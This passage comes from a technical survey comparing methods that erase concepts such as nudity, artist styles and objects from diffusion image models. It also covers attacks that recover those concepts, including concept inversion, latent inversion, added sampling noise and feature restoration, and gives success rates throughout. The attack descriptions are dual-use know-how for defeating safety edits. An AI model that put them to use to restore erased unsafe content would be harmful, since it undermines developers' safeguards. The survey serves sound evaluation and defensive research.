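Nguyen and colleagues designed SuMa for narrow concepts, such as a dog breed or a fictional character. While STEREO pushes the model's predictions away from the concept, SuMa moves the concept onto something harmless nearby so that the weights need to change less.

SuMa begins with three rounds of textual inversion, using concept ablation to erase each result before the next round. It keeps two embeddings from each round: the final one, which produces images of the concept, and the one from step 50, which produces images of only its general category.

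The program encodes both sets and multiplies them by the key and value matrices of each cross-attention layer. In each layer, the three final embeddings span a target subspace and the three early ones span a reference subspace. The matrix

$$P=V(V^TV)^{-1}V^T$$

maps any vector to the nearest point in the reference subspace, where the columns of $V$ are the three early embeddings after multiplication. Let $u_j$ and $v_j$ be the encoded final and early embeddings from round $j$, $W$ a layer's original matrix and $W'$ its new one. For each matrix, training minimizes

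$$L_{\mathrm{sub}}=\sum_{j}\big\lVert W'u_j-P\,Wu_j\big\rVert_2^2+\sum_j\big\lVert W'v_j-Wv_j\big\rVert_2^2.$$

The first sum moves the concept into the reference subspace, and the second keeps the harmless category where it was. (The printed version uses one symbol for both matrices. This version separates them and simplifies the second sum.)

For example, suppose the reference subspace contains every vector whose third number is zero, and the springer's key is (0.6, 0.3, 0.7). The nearest point in the subspace is (0.6, 0.3, 0). The edit keeps the part of the key that springers share with dogs in general and removes the rest. In Nguyen and colleagues' sample images, attacking the springer model produces an ordinary dog.

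The mapping alone is not enough, so SuMa also uses concept ablation's loss, which trains the same matrices but is computed from the resulting noise predictions. Adding this loss cut concept inversion's recovery of English springers from 37% of images to 12%, and of Van Gogh's style from 76% to 5%.

In the main comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack recovered springers in 86% of the original model's images, 11% of SuMa's and 6% of STEREO's. FID was 17.0 for the original, 18.6 for SuMa and 27.5 for STEREO. By these figures, SuMa was slightly less resistant than STEREO but had much better image quality. The pattern was similar for Van Gogh, where the attack succeeded 5% of the time against SuMa and never against STEREO, and FID was 17.18 for SuMa and 28.04 for STEREO.

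SuMa did less well on golf balls, where attacks succeeded 18% of the time, and on individual characters, where they succeeded 17% of the time on average. Its FID was also higher for the characters, at 22.34, because Nguyen and colleagues trained longer on them. They count an attack as defeated when it succeeds less than 20% of the time, which is a generous standard. If each image has an independent 18% chance of success, an attacker who generates ten has an 86% chance of getting at least one golf ball. Even at STEREO's 4% rate for golf balls, the chance is about one in three. Some of these successes may be classifier errors, but a low success rate mainly slows down an attacker who can generate many images.

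Changing SuMa's settings trades resistance to inversion against image quality. Taking the reference embedding from step 70 instead of step 50 improved average FID for the three object classes from 18.33 to 17.32 but, as described earlier, made the attack several times more successful. Pushing the target subspace away without a reference lowered the attack's success rate for springers to 8% but worsened FID to 21.96.

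### DUO and broad concepts

SuMa is not suited to erasing nudity because textual inversion reaches that concept in its early steps, leaving no harmless early embedding to use as a reference. For nudity, Nguyen and colleagues recommend an earlier method, DUO (Direct Unlearning Optimization), which works from images instead of embeddings.

According to the DUO paper, the method edits each unwanted image into a harmless version, for example by adding clothes. It then trains the model with Diffusion-DPO, a technique for learning from pairs of images in which one is preferred. The model learns to favor the edited image over the original, while an additional loss preserves its other abilities. Because the two images differ mainly in the unwanted content, the pair shows what to remove without relying on any particular prompt.

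In Nguyen and colleagues' implementation, concept inversion recovered nudity from DUO 7% of the time, with an FID of 17.56. Pushing the subspace away led to a 12% success rate and an FID of 22.12. But DUO failed on narrow concepts, where the attack succeeded 65% of the time for the three object classes and 92% of the time for individual characters.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this failure to the image pairs. Images of a clothed and an unclothed person differ clearly, but images of Grumpy Cat and another cat are nearly the same, so the pair gives the model little to learn from. When they tried turning Grumpy Cat into a dog instead, the model began drawing other cats as dogs too.

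### Subtracting a concept from the weights

STEREO and SuMa both need a list of inputs to erase, and an attacker can always look for one that is not on it. Four of the five researchers who introduced concept inversion tried to avoid such a list. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, fine-tune a copy of the model to generate the unwanted concept and record how much each weight changes. They then change the original model in the opposite direction:

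$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}-\theta).$$

The bracket contains the task vector, which is the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}$ minus the original weights $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. If fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, an edit with $\alpha=1$ lowers it to 0.47.

They tested the idea on a small model that draws MNIST digits from a prompt of eight numbers, few enough that they could try every prompt on a grid. Three values per number give 6,561 prompts, and five give 390,625. Three values for each of the 768 numbers in a token embedding would give about $10^{366}$.

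In one version of the experiment, the model was fine-tuned to draw other digits when the prompt asked for a 0. Other prompts still produced a 0 with high probability. In the second version, a copy of the model was fine-tuned to draw only zeros, without using the prompt, and the resulting change in its weights (the task vector) was subtracted from the original model's weights. This lowered the success of the best adversarial prompt at every grid resolution tested.

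Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. A small value leaves the concept in place, while a large one damages everything else, because the weights that help draw one concept also help draw others. To choose it, Pham and colleagues developed Diverse Inversion, which learns many embeddings of the concept at once and keeps them different from one another and from the concept's name. If none of these embeddings produces the concept after an edit, the edit is probably strong enough. They also use the embeddings to choose which weights to edit, and report that editing only some weights erases the concept better and does less harm.

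The recovered embeddings are used to test the edit but not as training examples, so the defence is less likely to work only against those embeddings. Pham and colleagues do not claim that it is guaranteed to work, and they suspect that for some models a long enough prompt may always recover the erased concept.

### BARRIER: protecting everything else

A developer who could prevent side effects could erase a concept more forcefully. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Like concept ablation, its erasure step trains the model's prediction for the unwanted prompt to match its prediction for a harmless one. The new part is a penalty on changes to the model's other responses.

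For each edited layer, the program records the activations (the numbers entering the layer) for images of the unwanted concept. It finds the few directions in which these activations vary most. In each direction, it marks the range containing the middle 90% of them and a protected margin on either side. The margins extend to the edges of the range that includes the activations for harmless images.

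The penalty uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single values. Suppose in one direction, measured from the concept's average, the concept's range runs from −1 to 1 and one margin runs from 1 to 3. If training raises the layer's weight for this direction by 0.1, the output in the margin changes by between 0.1 and 0.3. The penalty adds the squares of these two extremes, 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Keeping this sum small limits the change for every activation in the margin, including those that never appeared in training. UCE, by contrast, protects only a list of chosen concepts.

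However, the layer is linear, so changing its response to the concept in that direction also changes its response in the margins. In the example, the output changes by at most 0.1 inside the concept's range, which is less than it changes in the margin. Miksa and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty therefore also limits erasure, and a single setting controls the balance.

In a test on nudity using STEREO's setup, concept inversion succeeded against BARRIER on 13.68% of prompts (13 of 95), a much lower rate than against any of the tested methods without adversarial training. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 37.89%, reversing the usual pattern in which learned embeddings beat hard prompts. Inputs that restore the concept therefore exist, but concept inversion mostly failed to find them. UnlearnDiffAtk has an advantage because it searches again for each prompt, while concept inversion used one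 embedding for all 95. The 13.68% rate therefore understates what an attacker with the weights can recover.

FID rose to 16.61 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On Flux, it rose from 21.32 to 31.11, although the CLIP score hardly changed. Miksa and colleagues point out that FID registers any shift in overall appearance, even if the images still match their prompts. They also state that their mathematical bounds cover only how well other concepts are preserved and do not guarantee that the unwanted one is gone.

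### PARSE: removing directions without training the weights

PARSE, which *To Erase, or Not to Erase* introduced in July 2026, edits the values in the cross-attention layers. Its developers call it training-free because it calculates the edit directly, although it does train embeddings to find what the edit has missed. It works in three steps:

1. For every word piece in the vocabulary, measure how its prompt changes the denoiser's prediction. The pieces whose effect most resembles the concept's form an erase list, after a check of sample images removes false matches. The rest form a retain list.
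2. Remove from the erase list's directions any part that the retain list shares, then delete the remaining directions from the values.
3. Run textual inversion on the edited model, up to five times. If a new embedding has a large component outside both lists, add that component to the erased directions.

The deletion in step 2 uses the matrix $P=I-EE^T$, where the columns of $E$ are perpendicular directions of length one. In two dimensions, with $E=(1,0)^T$, $P$ turns every $(x,y)$ into $(0,y)$. This matrix has no inverse, so no input can restore the first number, as in the earlier example where UCE redirected "church" completely to "castle". The model might still draw the concept using the remaining directions, so the search in step 3 is necessary.

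The retain list has about 40,000 entries on average, while each value vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has at most 1,280 numbers. That many vectors would normally span the whole space and leave nothing to erase, so the method must reduce the list to fewer directions. The printed algorithm does not include this step.

PARSE has the best reported results of any method here. Concept inversion succeeded 3.41% of the time for nudity, 6.02% for Van Gogh and 8.58% for garbage trucks, and FID stayed within 0.2 of the original model's. Most of this resistance came from the vocabulary search. Removing step 3 raised the rates to 24%, 10% and 13%, while removing only the vocabulary search raised them to 64%, 40% and 58%.

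There are reasons to wait for another team to repeat these tests. The comparison figures for garbage trucks are very close to those Srivatsan and colleagues reported for tench: 9.76% versus 9.78% for STEREO, 92.70% versus 92.6% for RACE, and 91.32% versus 91.0% for AdvUnlearn. Such close agreement between different objects would be surprising. Nguyen and colleagues recovered garbage trucks from AdvUnlearn only 68% of the time.

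The learning rate printed for the attack is also too small to move an embedding far. It is probably a misprint, because the same table gives a 93.81% success rate against ESD, which an embedding that barely moved could not achieve. But if the ESD figure came from a different test, the printed rate may be correct, and the attack on PARSE may have been much weaker.

### Resistance and utility compared

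The table groups results by the team that ran the tests. The groups differ in concepts, prompts, classifiers and FID calculation, so only rows within a group are directly comparable. BARRIER appears in the first group because Miksa and colleagues followed Srivatsan and colleagues' setup.

| Tested by | Concept | Method | Concept inversion succeeded | FID | Increase in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
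| Srivatsan and colleagues | Nudity | Original model | 94.73% | 14.13 | – |
| | | AdvUnlearn | 66.31% | 15.84 | 1.71 |
| | | STEREO | 4.21% | 15.70 | 1.57 |
| Miksa and colleagues | | BARRIER | 13.68% | 16.61 | 2.48 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | English springer | Original model | 86% | 17.04 | – |
| | | AdvUnlearn | 83% | 18.81 | 1.77 |
| | | STEREO | 6% | 27.48 | 10.44 |
| | | SuMa | 11% | 18.64 | 1.60 |
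| Nguyen and colleagues | Nudity | DUO | 7% | 17.56 | 0.52 |
| *To Erase, or Not to Erase* | Garbage truck | Original model | 97.14% | 14.23 | – |
| | | AdvUnlearn | 91.32% | 14.98 | 0.75 |
| | | STEREO | 9.76% | 16.42 | 2.19 |
| | | PARSE | 8.58% | 14.42 | 0.19 |

Reports disagree most about how much STEREO reduces image quality. Its developers found that FID rose by 1.57 for nudity and 2.36 for tench. Nguyen and colleagues, using their own implementation, found increases of about ten points in every category. Their version also needed a third embedding to stop the attack, so it may differ from the original in an important way. SuMa's advantage depends heavily on the size of STEREO's FID increase. If the increase is really about two points, SuMa preserves image quality only slightly better than STEREO and resists the attack slightly less well.

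FID also misses some kinds of damage. It compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and does not measure whether a model can still draw the concepts closest to the erased one. It can even improve after an edit. When Srivatsan and colleagues erased nudity without learned embeddings, FID fell from 14.13 to 11.58.

The detector's counts for individual body parts suggest that FID may miss some side effects of erasure. On the full set of 4,703 I2P prompts, the detector found feet 63 times in the original model's images, 19 times after ESD and never after STEREO. Feet are not nudity, so STEREO probably changes how the model draws people more than removing nudity requires. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* shows sample images in which several methods for erasing garbage trucks also left the model unable to draw a tow truck, while PARSE did not.

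The same paper proposes a single score, BEUS, which combines resistance and FID on a scale from 0 to 1. Any such score depends on a judgment about how much damage to image quality is acceptable for a given amount of resistance. When calculated with natural logarithms, BEUS is about the same (0.37) for a model with a 5% attack success rate and an FID of 28 as for one with a 42% success rate and an FID of 14. Few developers would consider these models equally good, and their preference would depend on why they were erasing the concept.

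Computing time is a smaller obstacle. STEREO takes about 42 minutes per concept on one consumer GPU, according to its developers. PARSE takes 10.7 minutes on a faster GPU, after about five hours of preparation that developers can reuse for other concepts. S-GRACE is faster still but, as described earlier, does not stop concept inversion. Yin and colleagues say the shortcut behind its speed helps less as the search uses more examples, so a longer search might not make S-GRACE as resistant as the slower methods.

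Srivatsan and colleagues acknowledge that STEREO may struggle to erase several concepts while remaining resistant. Erasing more than one concept can also reduce image quality. Nguyen and colleagues erased one narrow concept with SuMa and then nudity with DUO. FID, for which lower is better, rose from 17.56 with DUO alone to 18.21 when the first concept was the English springer and 23.24 when it was Grumpy Cat. The attack on nudity still succeeded no more than 5% of the time, but they did not report whether the springer or Grumpy Cat stayed erased after the second edit.

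## If a model resists inversion, is the concept gone?

A model that resists inversion may still contain the concept. STEREO and PARSE hold concept inversion to low success rates, but a learned embedding is only one way to recover a concept. Other tests start from part of a picture, from specially chosen noise or from inside the network, and some have recovered concepts that learned embeddings did not. These tests can also mislead, because several of them supply much of the concept themselves. A low success rate may also only mean that the attack was weak.

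### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Stable Diffusion produces a coherent picture even for a nonsense prompt such as "asdf hjasfk". A picture without a church therefore doesn't reveal whether the model has lost the ability to draw churches or has only stopped using it for that prompt. Lu and colleagues call the two possibilities avoidance and destruction:

- In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes where a prompt steers the sampling but leaves the ability to draw the concept in place. This is close to Pham and colleagues' input filtering.
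- In destruction-based removal, the edit makes pictures of the concept unlikely for any input. The prompt still steers toward the concept, and the model draws the nearest thing it can.

They erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4: the ten Imagenette objects and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Of their seven methods, only gradient ascent is new here. It reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the noise-prediction error on 500 pictures of the concept.

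The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept under each test. The last column shows how often it recognized concepts the edit was supposed to leave alone.

| Method | Name in prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Inpainting | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
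| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 68.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 63.8% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 66.8% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 61.7% | 52.2% |
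| Original model | – | – | – | 78.0% | 78.0% | – | 77.7% | – |

Textual inversion has the highest average recovery rate of the tests other than inpainting, at 34%, and Lu and colleagues judge it the strongest overall. Completion after ten steps is close behind at 33%, however, and textual inversion recovered the most for only three of the seven erasure methods (UCE, ESD-x and RECE), while another test did better on each of the other four. A developer who relied on textual inversion alone would have measured a recovery rate of 6.3% for STEREO, although completion reached 21.2%.

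### Completing a picture that another model began

In the completion test, the original model runs the first five or ten of 50 sampling steps, and the erased model runs the rest. By the tenth step the original model may already have laid out the church, which leaves less for the erased model to add, so a high rate could come from the original model's steps.

With the same head start, the gradient ascent models completed the concept in only 3.2% of images, compared with 21.2% for the STEREO models. Gradient ascent also did about as much damage to unrelated concepts as STEREO did, so the head start and general damage can't fully explain STEREO's result. The STEREO models probably still contain something that helps them finish these pictures.

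The inpainting rates are much less informative than they look. Lu and colleagues covered the center of each picture, about 19% of its area, with a white square and had the model fill it in. They then ran the classifier on the whole picture, so it could often recognize a church from the part the original model had drawn. This explains why even gradient ascent scores 61.7%.

A better measure is the CLIP score inside the square, which compares the filled-in part with the concept's name. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for task vectors and 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector model filled in recognizable pieces of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, although textual inversion had mostly failed against task vectors.

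### Adding noise during sampling

The added-noise test needs no training and no example images. After each denoising step, the program adds some random noise back:

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=(\tilde x_t-\alpha\,\epsilon_D)+\eta\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\alpha\,\epsilon_D$ is the noise that the sampler removes, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the fresh noise. The fresh noise pushes the picture off its usual path, possibly to a concept that the edit had steered it away from. In one example with a church, this test succeeded against gradient ascent and STEREO, where textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

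The rates in the table are generous, however, because for each prompt Lu and colleagues generated 24 images with different noise settings and kept the one that best matched the concept according to CLIP. Their appendix includes a proof sketch that noise can bring a concept back, but the sketch assumes that the model has kept traces of the concept, so it can't show that any remain.

In a simpler test from the same appendix, the erased concept appeared in 13.0% of images from ESD-u, 20.4% from ESD-x and 16.9% from UCE when the images were made with an ordinary sampler that adds a standard amount of noise. With the usual deterministic sampler, the rates were close to zero. A developer who tests an erased model with only one sampler can miss failures that a user would find by changing a setting.

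### Does resistance mean destruction?

If an edit destroys a concept, the model should keep drawing the same nearby substitute, whereas a model that only avoids the concept should draw more varied ones. Lu and colleagues checked this by generating 25 images per concept at increasing strengths of erasure. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one substitute, while the two ESD variants gave more varied pictures. This fits their distinction, although they acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes. Concept ablation, for example, trains the model to draw a chosen substitute.

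The three methods that best resisted textual inversion also did the most harm to the model's performance on unrelated concepts. The original model scores about 78% on those concepts. STEREO and gradient ascent lowered that score by about 25 percentage points and task vectors by about 18, while UCE, RECE and the ESD variants lowered it by between 3 and 8.

STEREO's loss is surprising, because its developers reported that FID rose by only about two points. FID can miss damage to particular objects. The two groups' erased models may also have differed, but Lu and colleagues' appendix doesn't list their training settings for STEREO. On this evidence, STEREO belongs somewhere between the two categories, because it resists almost every input Lu and colleagues tried but can still finish some pictures of a supposedly erased concept.

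### Searching for the starting noise

Textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk work through the prompt, which is what most defences protect. Latent inversion leaves the prompt empty and searches for starting noise instead. It relies on DDIM, a sampler that can run without randomness, so the starting noise fully determines the picture. The attacker takes a picture of the concept, runs the sampler backward to find the noise that would produce it, then runs the erased model forward from that noise.

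Weng and colleagues included this attack in M-ErasureBench. When the attacker had access to the erased model and used an empty prompt, the concept reappeared in more than 90% of images for erasure methods without adversarial training. Weng and colleagues also propose a safeguard that uses the original model's attention to locate the concept in the partly formed image and replaces that area with fresh noise. The safeguard lowered the rate by up to 40%, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out.

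Running the sampler backward is only approximate. Each backward step has to satisfy

$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,\varnothing,t),$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are known constants and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. The standard method uses the noise prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead, and the small errors add up over 50 steps. *TINA* adjusts $z_t$ 25 times at every step until the two sides nearly agree.

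The improved search recovered tench from STEREO in 72.0% of cases, compared with 2.0% for concept inversion. It recovered Van Gogh's style from STEREO in 44.0% of cases, compared with 4.0%. In the failures, the layout of the painting usually returned without the brushwork and colors. The paper concludes that current methods hide visual knowledge rather than remove it.

### What a random network can reconstruct

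In *TINA+*, the same researchers found a serious problem with this conclusion. They ran the attack on a denoiser with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60.0% of cases and one celebrity's likeness in 88.0%. The standard backward run scored 48.0% and 86.0%. The untrained network did better on Van Gogh than STEREO's 44.0%, so that figure alone is not evidence that STEREO left the style in the model. Weng and colleagues used the standard backward run, so their rates need the same caution.

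The random network succeeds because the search can store the picture in the starting noise. Such noise looks unlike the noise in normal sampling, and in particular its numbers are too small. If $z_0$ is the latent of the picture, $D$ is how many numbers it contains, and $\alpha_t$ is the constant from the noise-mixing formula, the expected sum of squares at step $t$ is

$$m_t=\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2+(1-\alpha_t)D.$$

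Suppose the squares in $z_0$ add up to 12,000. With $D$ = 16,384 and $\alpha_t$ = 0.5, the expected sum of squares in the noised latent is 14,192, with a standard deviation of about 142. The revised attack penalizes a latent whose sum is more than ten standard deviations below the expected value, here below about 12,770. It also starts the backward run from a normally noised version of the picture, because the first few steps are unstable.

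With these changes, the success rate on the random network fell to zero for both concepts. On STEREO, it was still 46.0% for Van Gogh and between 66.0% and 80.0% for four objects. These results are much better evidence that something survived the erasure.

A successful reconstruction still doesn't prove that the erased concept survived. People use backward sampling to edit their own photographs, so it has to work for things that weren't in the model's training data. A network trained on millions of ordinary pictures, but none of tench, might reconstruct a tench from what it learned about fish, hands and water. A random network has learned nothing, so comparing the model with one can't rule this out.

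According to *TINA*, the PixArt model cannot draw tench, so the researchers tested parachutes on it instead. Running the attack on PixArt with pictures of tench would have been a suitable control, because it would have shown how often the attack reconstructs something the model can't normally draw. Each success also reproduces only the one picture that the search fitted the noise to.

### Restoring a signal inside the model

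Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked inside the denoiser with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, so that researchers can examine and change the features separately. Their audit works as follows:

1. Run the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog".
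2. Train sparse autoencoders on the original model's activations at three places in the denoiser.
3. At each place, choose ten features that respond to the concept in the original model but much less in the erased one.
4. Add these features to the erased model's activations while it draws new scenes. The weights and prompts stay the same.

Each feature gets the score $A(1-R)$. $A$ is the average difference between the paired prompts in the original model, divided by the spread of that difference. $R$ is the share of the average difference that remains after erasure. If a feature's average difference is 0.8, with a spread of 0.4, then $A=2$. If the average difference drops to 0.2 after erasure, then $R=0.25$ and the score is 1.5.

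Shi and colleagues tested 13 concepts and six erasure methods, which gave 67 usable combinations. They counted a recovery when the chosen features beat random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. The concept was recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations, including 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity and 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos. After UCE had erased cats, the chosen features brought them back in 76% of images, and random features never did.

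The total of 40 is optimistic because Shi and colleagues used two rules for choosing where to intervene and counted a combination if either rule worked. Separately, the rules gave 22 and 37 recoveries. Some detections were also only partial, such as cat fur without a cat. In a new test on cats after UCE, with the features fixed in advance, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features. On Flux, the result was 11 of 48, compared with 8 of 48 for random features, too close to support a conclusion.

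Five of the six methods change only the cross-attention layers. For these, the recoveries suggest that the rest of the denoiser can still turn an internal signal for "cat" into a picture of a cat once something restores the signal, as avoidance would predict. But the restored signal comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Shi and colleagues leave open how much of the concept the erased models had kept.

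The failures are inconclusive too. For styles, adding the average difference in activations, without choosing features, succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 24% for the chosen features under the better of the two rules. A style that didn't return in the main audit may therefore still be recoverable by another method.

### When a low rate means a weak attack

A search for an embedding can fail because no good embedding exists, or because the search stopped too early, moved too little or learned the wrong thing. *TINA* contains a clear case of learning the wrong thing. It ran concept inversion for Van Gogh's style on six generated paintings, and the embedding mostly learned to produce portraits of Van Gogh himself. The attack scored 8.0% on ESD and 44.0% on AdvUnlearn. Taken literally, these figures would mean that ESD, which has no special protection, is far more resistant than AdvUnlearn,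 which was built to withstand attacks. The 44.0% also falls between the 28% and 83% from the two studies compared earlier.

The next table compares the settings of four studies that tried to recover erased objects. With the Adam optimizer, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how much each number in the embedding can change.

| Study | Images per embedding | Steps | Learning rate | Rough limit | Detector | Recovery from ESD | Recovery from UCE |
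|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | 30 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 | ResNet-50 | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | 100 | 3,000 | 0.0005 | 1.5 | ResNet-50 | 31.8% | 71.2% |
| Weng and colleagues | 1 | 1,500 | 0.0005 | 0.75 | GroundingDINO | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| *TINA*, tench only | 30 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 | ResNet-50 | 40.0% | – |

The settings alone don't predict the results. Weng and colleagues' embeddings could move the least, yet they had the highest success rates, probably because of the single-picture embeddings and lenient detector discussed earlier. Lu and colleagues recovered more than Pham and colleagues from UCE but much less from ESD, so neither attack was consistently stronger. The erased models also differed. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for 200 steps, while its developers used 1,000.

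The earlier doubts about PARSE's settings need correcting. The learning rate of 0.000002 in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* probably doesn't belong to the evaluation. The paper gives that rate for "TI", its name for the defence's own search for missed embeddings, and calls the attack that tests the finished model "CCE". The small rate is therefore no reason to think the test was weak. But the implementation details list no learning rate or number of steps for the test, so readers can't tell how strong it was.

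A more serious problem is that the paper reports identical results for different concepts. Its main table lists concept inversion's success rates for Van Gogh on the original model and on models erased with eight earlier methods. The supplement lists the same nine rates, to two decimal places, for Monet. The nine rates for garbage trucks also reappear for parachutes. Separate experiments would almost never agree this closely, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

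### What a test report should state

To interpret a success rate, a reader needs to know:

- How the developer trained the erased model, and how often it still draws the concept when the prompt names it. If the rate is already 20%, an attack that reaches 25% has added little.
- The number and source of the example images, the starting word, the optimizer, the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of separate searches. A defence that survives one short search may fail against a longer one.
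- The prompts, the sampler, the number of images and any selection among them. The best of 24 attempts is not comparable with a single attempt.
- The detector, the threshold for a success, and how often the detector raises false alarms on pictures without the concept.
- The success rate of the same attack on the original model. Without it, a reader can't tell a strong defence from a weak attack.
- The damage to other concepts, especially closely related ones, measured on the same erased model that faced the attack.

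To support a claim that the concept is gone from the weights, the developer also needs to report tests that don't use the prompt, and to run every test on the control described earlier, a model trained without the concept. None of these studies includes such a comparison for a full-size image generator.
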